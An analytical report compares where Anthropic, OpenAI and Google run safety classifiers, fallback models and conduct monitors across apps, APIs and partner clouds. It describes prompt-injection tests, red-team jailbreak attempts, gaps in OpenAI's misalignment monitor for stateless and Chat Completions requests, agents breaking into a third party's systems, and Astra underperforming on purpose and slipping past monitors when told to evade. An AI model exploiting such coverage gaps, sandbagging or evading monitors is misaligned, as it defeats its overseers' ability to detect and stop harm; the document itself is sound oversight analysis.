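In its most direct test of its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic runs them on examples of harmful exchanges without going through any product. It measures recall, which is the share of these exchanges that the classifiers flag. The test scores each model's own deployed safeguards, and Anthropic reports that those of Fable 5.1 "fully saturate" it, leaving no room for a higher score. This result shows that the classifiers recognise the harmful material in this set when they receive it, but it doesn't show which products send them traffic.

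Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers block defensive work, since a classifier could achieve high recall by blocking everything. It took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had another model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic does not say how much of the sample came from apps and how much from API customers. Customers who do a lot of security work may see a different rate.

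Anthropic runs an automated attacker against its models in a closed environment because fixed examples cannot show how well a classifier resists someone who keeps trying. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The company says the attacker has access to the model's "endpoint" but does not specify which one.

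Contracted outside testers also tried to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

| Tester | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code files | 24 scenarios | Vulnerabilities found and in some cases demonstrated, as Anthropic's policy permits; no working exploit |
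| Gray Swan, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on two dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones |

Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that six others had produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers produced an exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic says it expects less capable models to achieve comparable results without Fable. If so, Fable added little, but Anthropic does not report a test in which the weaker model worked alone.

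For each of these tests, Anthropic names the model and the scale of the effort but not the endpoint. Elsewhere in the card, it says that outside evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers enabled, so it is reasonable to assume they were on. It is unclear whether testers whose requests were flagged saw a block or an answer from Opus 4.8, an older model, because flagged requests pass to that model "on most interfaces", which implies that some interfaces block them instead. The testers' accounts may also have had special treatment, since a contractor hired to send thousands of requests for exploits presumably would not face the warning or ban that an ordinary customer could expect.

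If Anthropic runs the same classifiers with the same settings at every endpoint, neither point weakens the results much, because the testers faced the same protections as any customer. A reader who uses an endpoint other than the one tested needs Anthropic to confirm that the classifiers there are the same, because the test results can't show this.

### Prompt injection and the effect of fallback

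Anthropic describes its configurations most fully in its tests of prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries it out as if the user had given it. The main defence outside the model is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

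The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1.

| Environment | Without the probes | With added protection |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Browser use in Claude Cowork | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |

In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection if they keep trying. These scores are therefore not estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

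Anthropic describes the stronger coding attacker's 56.87% as the rate "without safeguards". The column heading is more accurate, because the probes were off but the classifiers for cybersecurity and biology were on and could pass requests to another model. They did so for about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came from an answer by the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly, and none of those attacks succeeded. The pattern was the same for the earlier attacker, which had no successes among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

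A safeguard against one kind of misuse thus appears to have made the service more vulnerable to another. The classifier is meant to stop people from using a powerful model for hacking, but when it triggers, an older model that is easier to hijack takes over. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier chose which requests each model received, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been less potent. Even so, testing only the bare model would have missed the problem, and the resulting score would not have been a lower limit on the safety of the full service. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

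The effect of fallback depends on the task. When the model operated a computer through its screen, only 10% of requests fell back to an older model, and two of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks occurred in sessions that had fallen back. Customers whose agents write code have more reason to ask about fallback than those whose agents fill in forms.

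For the browser test, Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork. It turned the probes off to compare the raw models, but states that this version without safeguards "does not exist" in Cowork, which always runs them. The 0% result is therefore the relevant one for Cowork users with auto mode on. It comes from 1,100 attempts using attacks that testers had first developed against an older model. Even if the attempts were fully independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

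The reasoning setting also affects the robustness scores. In the computer-use test without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. In results for earlier cards, Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs as having no reasoning. The testers' software had not requested reasoning, but a change in the API's defaults had left it on. A customer who relies on default settings could likewise end up with a different configuration without changing anything.

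### Comparing developers and dates

Scores from different developers are hard to compare even when one outside firm runs the test. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of 1,804 prompt-injection attacks, built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, a 9.2% chance against the strongest competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a 24% to 53% chance against most of the others.

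The models did not all have the same protections. Gray Swan tested Claude with its standard classifiers on and its prompt-injection probes off. Anthropic writes that, as far as it understands, Gray Swan tested the other developers' models on their public endpoints, which may include extra safeguards. If they do, Anthropic's lead is larger than it looks. Claude's classifiers could also have raised or lowered its score by sending some requests to a fallback model, but attacks on this benchmark succeeded about equally often whichever model answered. The ranking is probably sound, but the exact gaps between developers are less certain.

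OpenAI reports that resistance to prompt injection attacks hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, averaged over individual queries. This average cannot be compared with Anthropic's figure, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, because repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. This calculation only illustrates how much the choice of measure matters, because OpenAI also used different attacks.

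Anthropic's newer releases still have separate columns for the API and claude.ai. In the October summaries, Anthropic explains both settings in plain language and reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% on the API and 99.0% on claude.ai for treating opposing political requests even-handedly. The model acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers on the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where its prompt includes an instruction to engage fairly across viewpoints. Anthropic states that its agent tests measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products unless otherwise noted.

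Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) keeps the division between Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new card chapter by chapter and shows that it still has separate chapters on harmful requests and on agents. A customer moving from 5.1 to 5.2 should take scores from the new card, because a refusal rate is specific to the weights and prompt that produced it.

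The test itself can also change. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code. In October, when Anthropic republished the score for comparison with Haiku 5.5, the figure was 88.5%. For harmful computer tasks, the score rose from 85.71% to 87.5%. Anthropic often attributes such shifts in older models' scores to routine updates of its evaluations. The 1.8-point drop in the Claude Code score is slightly larger than the gap by which Fable 5.1 trails Opus 5 on harmful requests over the API. Readers comparing models should therefore take both scores from the same document as well as the same column.

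## Where classifiers and real-time monitors run

Most classifiers in the September 2026 cards check whether a person is seeking help with weapons or hacking. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced a monitor that checks the model's own conduct. OpenAI names the interfaces this monitor covers and one it does not, so readers can compare a headline claim about "all" use with the details.

### OpenAI's misalignment monitor

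OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that the company's misalignment monitoring now covers "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment" of the model. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and it is tool-using when the model can act through other software, for example by editing files or browsing the web. The same sentence appears in the summary at the front of the system card.

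Before Astra's release, AI agents running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, those safeguards already existed but did not cover the environment where the agents were working.

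The new monitor examines the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It checks for problems such as the model transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes the user did not request. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes and that it may miss some misbehaviour.

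How much the monitor can do depends on how a customer reaches Astra.

| Route to Astra | Does the monitor run? | Can it link requests into one task? | What happens after a serious flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes | It can pause or end the conversation; the user may be able to review the action and resume |
| Responses API, with persistent chain of thought or WebSockets | Yes | Yes | It can stop the conversation, which cannot resume |
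| Responses API, with neither | Yes | No | It cannot pause the conversation automatically but can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | – | – |

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the Responses and Chat Completions APIs are two of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open between the customer's software and OpenAI's servers. With persistent chain of thought, the model's reasoning carries over from one request to the next. Requests that use neither a WebSocket nor persistent chain of thought are "stateless", meaning they have no lasting identifier that ties them to the rest of the conversation.

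The missing link between requests matters because a series of ordinary steps can add up to something the user never wanted. For example, an agent might open a customer database in one request and send a file to an outside address in the next. Either step could be legitimate, but together they look suspicious. A customer's software may resend earlier messages with each new request, which would restore some of the history, but OpenAI states that the system cannot assemble the complete sequence.

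The card shows that for stateless API requests, the customer can get an alert but not an automatic stop. This contradicts OpenAI's statement, two days before the card came out, that if the monitor pauses a task on "other surfaces like the API, the task will stop". A company that wants OpenAI to be able to halt a runaway agent on the Responses API therefore needs persistent chain of thought or a WebSocket connection.

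False alarms also affect users differently depending on the product. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. A Codex user may be able to check what the agent did and let it continue. On the API, the conversation ends and the customer's software has to start a new one. Enterprise customers can set up webhooks, which send automatic messages to their own systems, so their security staff receive alerts from ChatGPT, Codex and the API in one place.

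### Whether the headline matches the detail

OpenAI says it leaves out the Chat Completions API because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. This explanation leaves open whether Astra can call tools there with its reasoning switched off. If it can, the word "all" makes the headline too broad, but if Astra cannot use tools there at all, the headline is accurate because there is no tool use to monitor.

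Some customers have probably been calling tools through Chat Completions with other models, since OpenAI's developer guide advises those switching to GPT-6.1 Terra to move any such calls to the Responses API. Customers can also set Terra's reasoning to "none". These facts concern a different model and don't establish what Astra can do on Chat Completions, but together they make tool use without reasoning a realistic possibility. In that case, the monitor could still examine actions, inputs and outputs, but it would have no chain of thought to examine.

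The headline is a fair summary for ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API if "monitoring" means only that the system examines the traffic. It would mislead a customer who assumed OpenAI can also stop the agent in every case. For Chat Completions, the headline needed a qualification, or at least a statement that Astra cannot use tools there.

OpenAI deserves credit for using the card to disclose the exclusion, the reason for it, and the weaker coverage of stateless requests. Customers who know which OpenAI interface they use can look up how the monitor applies to them.

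The overview also describes the external system as one that "parallels our internal setup". The two share a design, but OpenAI's internal rules are stricter. It monitors all of its own tool-using work with Astra, and the system pages staff who can shut a workload down. OpenAI also paused noncompliant internal workloads until they complied with its new safeguards. Outside the company, it kept Chat Completions available without the monitor and accepted that it could not automatically pause stateless requests.

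It is unclear whether the headline's phrase "our external deployment" covers the cloud platforms. OpenAI's launch announcement lists Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock among the ways to reach Astra, but the card's passage on the monitor mentions neither.

Wider coverage would not by itself make the monitor reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors flagging it, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade. Without such instructions, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

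OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The external monitor is based on the internal one, so it probably has similar weaknesses.

### OpenAI's misuse monitor

A separate system checks for people who try to misuse Astra in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It is a later version of the two-stage system that OpenAI described for GPT-5, and OpenAI sets out its steps as follows:

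1. Fast classifiers check whether the content concerns one of the covered subjects. Some of them work from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it produces an answer. A flag from any one classifier is enough to send the content to the next stage.
2. A reasoning model that OpenAI trained for this purpose decides which category of threat the answer belongs to, if any.
3. The system blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

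The slower model examines only what the fast classifiers have flagged, which keeps costs down but means it cannot catch anything they miss. The monitor also restricts some activity that the monitored model is not trained to refuse, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws by users outside OpenAI's vetted-access programme for cybersecurity.

OpenAI states that it uses this two-stage system "for all conversations". As with its earlier "100%" claim for GPT-5, it doesn't name a product or interface. Read literally, the claim includes conversations on the Chat Completions API. The card excludes that API in its passage on misalignment, but the exclusion applies only to the misalignment monitor, so it doesn't show that the misuse monitor is missing there too.

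The word "conversation" suits ChatGPT better than it suits an API. A ChatGPT conversation has a beginning and a history that the service keeps, but some requests on the Responses API have no lasting conversation identifier, as OpenAI explains in its account of the other monitor. The misuse monitor could treat each of those requests as a separate conversation. It would then screen all of them, but it might have less context for a project spread over many requests. That context matters because OpenAI's threat analysis includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

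The first stage covers "all conversations" but checks them only for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, the areas where OpenAI has deployed the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires. For violence or self-harm, a customer has to look elsewhere in the card, at the trained refusals and other protections.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which track the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI first used this safeguard with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

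OpenAI uses this interruption only for "higher risk use cases", not "all conversations", and the phrase could mean certain subjects, accounts or products. The card can easily confuse readers about this scope because the first stage of the general monitor also includes activation-based classifiers. Customers can conclude from the card that OpenAI checks the topic of every conversation, but not that it would interrupt a harmful answer partway through.

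Customers who switch models can't assume that the new model has the same interruption, because OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each model. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 models, uses the safeguards described for GPT-5.6 Luna. But its account of the first use of activation classifiers mentions only GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The Astra card therefore gives Luna's customers no reason to expect activation classifiers, and they would need to check the GPT-5.6 card.

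Four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They used a testing API that told them which stage had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't see, so their attacks were a harder test than most real ones. But they tested the safeguards on that API, and customers still have to take OpenAI's word that the public interfaces have the same ones.

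### Anthropic's probe, classifier and fallback

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguard for Claude Fable 5.1 also has two stages, the second of which uses more compute. First, a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then assesses the flagged conversation, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block.

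Anthropic trained this second-stage classifier on examples of harmful exchanges altered to resemble the jailbreaks that concern it most. It then added attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that try to get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks done by agents, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

Anthropic says the probe screens "all traffic". TheSentence appears in an explanation of Fable's safeguards, so it probably means all traffic to Fable 5.1, whether from the chat app, the coding product or the API. If Anthropic means the phrase literally, the coverage is broad, but it doesn't list the routes, so a customer can't look up whether a particular one is included.

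The phrase may not cover Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. All Claude Enterprise customers can use it, and it runs on Mythos 5.1, the configuration with more permissive safeguards. When Anthropic introduces the product in the card, it does not specify which of Fable's classifiers, if any, also run on it. Some relaxation would make sense, since a tool for finding vulnerabilities would be of little use if a classifier kept stopping it. The product's narrow purpose also limits what someone could ask of it.

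When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, Fable 5.1 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 "on most interfaces". That qualifier applies to the fallback, not the screening. On the other interfaces, Anthropic presumably blocks the request without providing a substitute answer, as the main API did by default under Fable 5's restriction on AI development. The September card does not list which interfaces have the fallback.

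For an ordinary user, the difference mostly affects convenience, since an answer from an older model may be better than none. It is more serious for a company that runs software on the API. Its program has to handle a refusal in the middle of a task if there is no fallback, and otherwise may continue with a different model. In Anthropic's coding tests, that model was easier to hijack through hidden instructions.

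Anthropic also cites the classifiers as its reason for reporting no cybersecurity capability scores for Fable 5.1. They fired consistently in all the capability tests, it says, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Fable would be even less useful to an attacker on an interface that blocks without a fallback, so the missing list of interfaces does not weaken this argument. But the argument depends on the classifiers running everywhere that customers can reach Fable, and the card's evidence for this is the phrase "all traffic".

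The conclusion also doesn't apply to all "cyber tasks". Fable 5.1's safeguards now allow users at every access level to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still block the same work on compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Fable can therefore answer source-code requests itself, and its performance on them may differ from that of Opus 4.8.

In its 9 November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic attributes safeguards to the model by name, writing that "Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and that these allow the company to offer the model to all users. Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, so the sentence can only describe the service that Anthropic runs around it. The sentence doesn't specify which interfaces that service includes.

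### The August update to the biology classifier

Anthropic reported a specific figure for its biology safeguard but described the products it covers in broad terms. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every question on the subject, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A more precise version in the August update cut fallbacks by about 85%, a drop Anthropic reported "across our product surfaces".

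Anthropic made the new version by rewriting the rules for what content the classifier allows, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new data. Fable should now answer many more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and give health professionals more help with clinical work. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to Claude Opus 5.

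The 85% figure measures how much less often users lose access to the stronger model, but not how much of Anthropic's traffic the classifier screens. A fallback can happen only where the classifier runs and another model is available to answer. An interface that only blocks flagged requests would have no fallbacks, unless Anthropic counted blocks as fallbacks.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between products. Suppose 90% of biology fallbacks occurred in the chat app and 10% on the API. If fallbacks fell by 90% in the app and 40% on the API, the total would fall by 85%, but a hospital using Fable through the API would notice much less improvement than that. Anthropic's main text doesn't break the figure down by product, so customers with specialised uses should measure the change on their own requests.

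In the same announcement, Anthropic writes that a triggered classifier sends the user's request to Opus 5, and mentions no exceptions for any interface. The September card uses the more careful wording "on most interfaces" for cybersecurity. The same restriction may well apply to biology, because an interface's ability to switch models probably does not depend on the subject of the request.

It is also slightly unclear which biology classifier Fable 5.1 received. Anthropic wrote in September that it was releasing the model with "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". It more likely meant the August version, since reverting to the older one would have undone its own improvement only weeks later, but the phrase could literally mean the broad classifier from the June launch.

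### Google's filters for Gemini on its own cloud

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through Google Cloud, where customers set many of the filters themselves. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, separates the protections that are always present from those that customers adjust or add.

Google's default safeguards are the model's own training and filters that customers cannot configure. The filters are designed to prevent the model from outputting child sexual abuse material or reciting copyrighted text. Google recommends relying on these defaults alone for work "where no malicious input is expected", so a public chatbot would need more. It warns that determined attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks or prompt injection.

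Customers can add content filters for categories such as hate, harassment, sexual material and dangerous content, and choose how likely or severe a harm must be before a filter blocks the response. The example settings range from blocking low-level harms to blocking only high-level ones. Google does not state in the guide whether a customer can turn a filter off completely. The filters check only the model's responses, so a harmful request still reaches the model. Google describes them as robust against jailbreaks because they are separate from the model, but acknowledges that they can miss harmful content.

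Customers who want to screen prompts as well can pay for Model Armor, which checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and malicious software. It also works with AI applications on other companies' clouds. Customers can also have a second, cheaper Gemini model judge each request or answer against their own rules. Both options add cost and delay, and neither protects an application unless its builder sets it up.

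The guide is hard to compare directly with the two system cards. Google wrote it to help businesses choose settings, and much of it covers offensive or off-brand content, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic safeguards described above mainly address weapons, hacking and agents that exceed their instructions. The guide states more clearly than either card who is responsible for each filter. Two companies that build on the same Gemini model can have very different protection, and each can learn from the guide which parts it has to supply.

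The table lists what each company has written about where these safeguards run. The last column gives cases that the wording leaves open.

| Developer | Safeguard | Named endpoints | Named exclusions | Unstated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment monitor (Astra) | ChatGPT, Codex, Responses API | Chat Completions API; no linking or automatic pause for stateless Responses requests | Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock; tool use without reasoning on Chat Completions |
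| OpenAI | Two-stage misuse monitor (Astra) | None; "for all conversations" | None | What counts as a conversation when API requests are stateless |
| OpenAI | Interruption by activation classifiers (Astra) | None; "higher risk use cases" | None by name | Which subjects, accounts or products qualify |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity probe and classifier (Fable 5.1) | None; "all traffic" | None by route | Whether they also run in Claude Security |
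| Anthropic | Fallback to Opus 4.8 (Fable 5.1) | None; "on most interfaces" | Some interfaces, not named | Which interfaces block without a substitute answer |
| Anthropic | August biology update (Fable 5) | None in the main text; "across our product surfaces" | None in the main text | How far fallbacks fell in each product |
| Google | Fixed filters (Gemini) | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | None | Whether they screen other companies' models on the platform |
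| Google | Adjustable content filters (Gemini) | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Prompts; the filters check responses only | Whether a customer can switch one off |
| Google | Model Armor | Google Cloud and other clouds | None; customers have to buy it | How each customer configures it |

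## Endpoints run by cloud partners and other hosts

When a business buys a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may no longer run the classifiers, store the conversations or control the customer's account. In some arrangements the cloud company does all of this, and in others it handles little more than sign-in and billing. Amazon and Google each offer Claude both ways, so the cloud company's name alone doesn't show which arrangement a customer has.

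### Who runs Claude on each cloud

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 through Anthropic's own API and four cloud services. Two of the four belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS runs Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains how the platform differs from Bedrock. There, Anthropic processes customers' requests and Claude's answers, sets usage limits and applies the same data retention policy as on its own API. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy when they sign up. AWS tells them that Anthropic processes their data outside AWS's security boundary. Since the operator and the interface are the same as for the Claude API, the system card's claims about the API are more likely to hold on this platform than on Bedrock.

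On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and is the only company that processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model, so AWS presumably operates any classifier there day to day. Customers are bound by Anthropic's rules as well as AWS's, and AWS enforces both. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may scan automatically for breaches of its own terms and of the model developer's.

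Google Cloud offers a similar choice between a service that Google operates, covered in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and one that Anthropic manages, advertised in its *Claude on Google Cloud*.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Foundry has two hosting options and that Anthropic operates both. One runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and covers some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. The other runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure and is the only option for Fable. A company that buys Fable 5.1 from Microsoft therefore sends its requests to Anthropic.

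| How a customer buys Claude | Who runs the model | Where Fable runs | Can the service itself retry a blocked request on another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, or possibly elsewhere for older workspaces | Anthropic's pages differ |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Yes, if the customer turns it on |
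| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google Cloud | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | No |

### Who can read flagged requests and suspend a customer

Bedrock's arrangements for Fable changed within months of the first launch. In June 2026, customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic before they could use Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the data was kept for 30 days with human review, whereas data sent to earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed within AWS. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* still listed the data-sharing requirement in July.

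AWS has since taken over the review. AWS's *Data retention* says that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model developers. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse, and its staff may read conversations that a classifier has flagged.

AWS says some developers require human review for access to their models. For Fable, Anthropic sets this requirement and AWS carries it out. AWS also enforces it in software, so requests to Fable fail unless the customer has turned on a setting that permits the review. Anthropic still decides which Claude customers can be exempt from retention.

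The change means that one fewer company sees customers' conversations, but Anthropic's investigators are among those who no longer see them. Anthropic's card lists offline monitoring and investigation among its production safeguards. On Bedrock, AWS's staff do that work for Fable. AWS's policy does not specify whether they apply Anthropic's criteria or tell Anthropic what they learn without sharing the conversations themselves.

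It is also unclear whether the same review covers the newest model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists it as available, but a November version of AWS's abuse policy names only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS may not have updated the list.

For OpenAI's models other than the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. It mentions automated checks but no human review.

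In Foundry, by contrast, the developer reviews flagged content. For the Claude models that run on Azure, this content stays on Azure for Anthropic to examine, while the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's own systems.

AWS can suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or fails to answer its questions. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* describes what happens first:

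1. AWS's Trust & Safety team sends the customer an abuse report with a small sample of prompt identifiers.
2. The customer acknowledges the report within 24 hours and looks for the cause, which may be one end user or a weakness in the application.
3. The customer fixes the problem and tells AWS what it found, or explains why it believes there was no violation.

This procedure depends heavily on the customer's own records, but Bedrock's logging is off by default. Anthropic recommends that Bedrock customers keep at least 30 days of logs. On some models, they can also attach a profile to each of their own customers, which would help them trace a report to its source.

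On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer has accepted Anthropic's terms directly, so Anthropic presumably makes the decision to suspend.

### Whether Fable's classifiers run on partner clouds

Anthropic's September card says the cybersecurity probe screens "all traffic" to Fable 5.1 but lists no access routes. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that the model on Bedrock includes "blocking classifiers" for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that refusals are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. A Bedrock customer can therefore confirm from AWS, but not from the card, that these safeguards cover Bedrock.

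AWS names two subjects, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five kinds of refusal. The other three cover help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. Anthropic also says its billing rules for refusals apply "on every platform", which suggests that all five kinds can occur on Bedrock. However, a billing rule is weak evidence about where a classifier runs.

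In June 2026, Microsoft stated that Fable 5 on Foundry "applies additional input/output classifiers" that may refuse some requests. Another company operates these safeguards. Microsoft classes Claude as a non-Microsoft product, says it has not evaluated Anthropic's models, and advises customers to run their own safety tests. It also offers its own guardrails that developers can add.

Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a Google classifier that checks images in requests to Claude, but not Claude's answers, for child sexual abuse material. Google calls this classifier separate from the filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models", which confirms that some of Anthropic's filters come with Claude on Google's cloud but does not identify them. Google had published this wording by May 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so it does not show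 whether Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers run there.

Anthropic's developer documentation offers better evidence that the classifiers also run on partner clouds. Anthropic refunds part of the extra cost when a customer retries a refused request on another model, and its *Fallback credit* page lists Google Cloud, Bedrock and Foundry among the places where this works. The refund would serve little purpose if the classifiers never refused requests there.

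A partner cloud may run an older version of a classifier than the developer does. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the improved biology classifier launched on Anthropic's apps and its own developer platform on 6 August 2026, with Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "to follow". The 85% drop in fallbacks that Anthropic announced "across our product surfaces" therefore cannot have included the partner clouds at first. A hospital using Fable 5 through one of those clouds that week would still have had the older, broader classifier.

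The delay affected services run by Amazon and Google and two run by Anthropic itself, so customers cannot assume that a developer's own service gets updates immediately. Anthropic has since revised the article to cover Fable 5.1, but the article still gives no dates for the partner clouds.

### What a user sees after a block

Anthropic's developer and help pages supply much of the list of interfaces with fallback that its card leaves out.

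In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests switch to another model by default, and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. On the Claude API, the customer has to opt in. With one setting, Anthropic's servers retry the blocked request on another model and return a single answer, a feature called server-side fallback. Bedrock, the Google-managed service and Foundry do not support this feature. Customers there have to build the retry into their own software, although Anthropic supplies a component that handles most of the retry process.

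Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether Claude Platform on AWS has server-side fallback. A June 2026 version of *Refusals and fallback* listed the platform as one of two places with the feature. The newer version lists the Claude API and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud instead. But Anthropic's list of features missing from Claude Platform on AWS does not include fallback, so Anthropic may now count the platform as part of the Claude API.

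End users can see the difference. Suppose a toxicologist asks a question that Fable's biology classifier blocks. On claude.ai, Opus 5 would normally answer instead, with a label. An application built on Bedrock receives an empty reply marked as a refusal, and the category of the restriction. The toxicologist might then see an explanation, an answer from another model or a blank screen, depending on how the developer handles refusals. The refusal has the status code of a successful request, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. AWS tells customers to plan for refusals as "a primary response path".

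Opus 4.8 was the weak point in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests on coding, so the choice of model matters when a customer builds a retry for refused requests. A Bedrock application that passes a refused request to Opus 4.8 reintroduces that weakness, which it would avoid by only reporting the refusal.

The missing fallback also affects outside testing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a testing tool, Inspect, that can turn on Anthropic's fallback. Inspect ignores that option and displays a warning on Bedrock, Google's Vertex service and Azure. A test of Fable could therefore record a refusal on Bedrock where the same test on the Claude API would score an answer from Opus.

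### GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock and Azure

AWS began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock on 8 September 2026. Its documentation for the model lists the Responses and Chat Completions interfaces, as well as Converse, Bedrock's common interface for models from different companies. Unlike the page for Fable 5.1, the documentation has no passage on classifiers or human review. It refers readers to OpenAI's safety website.

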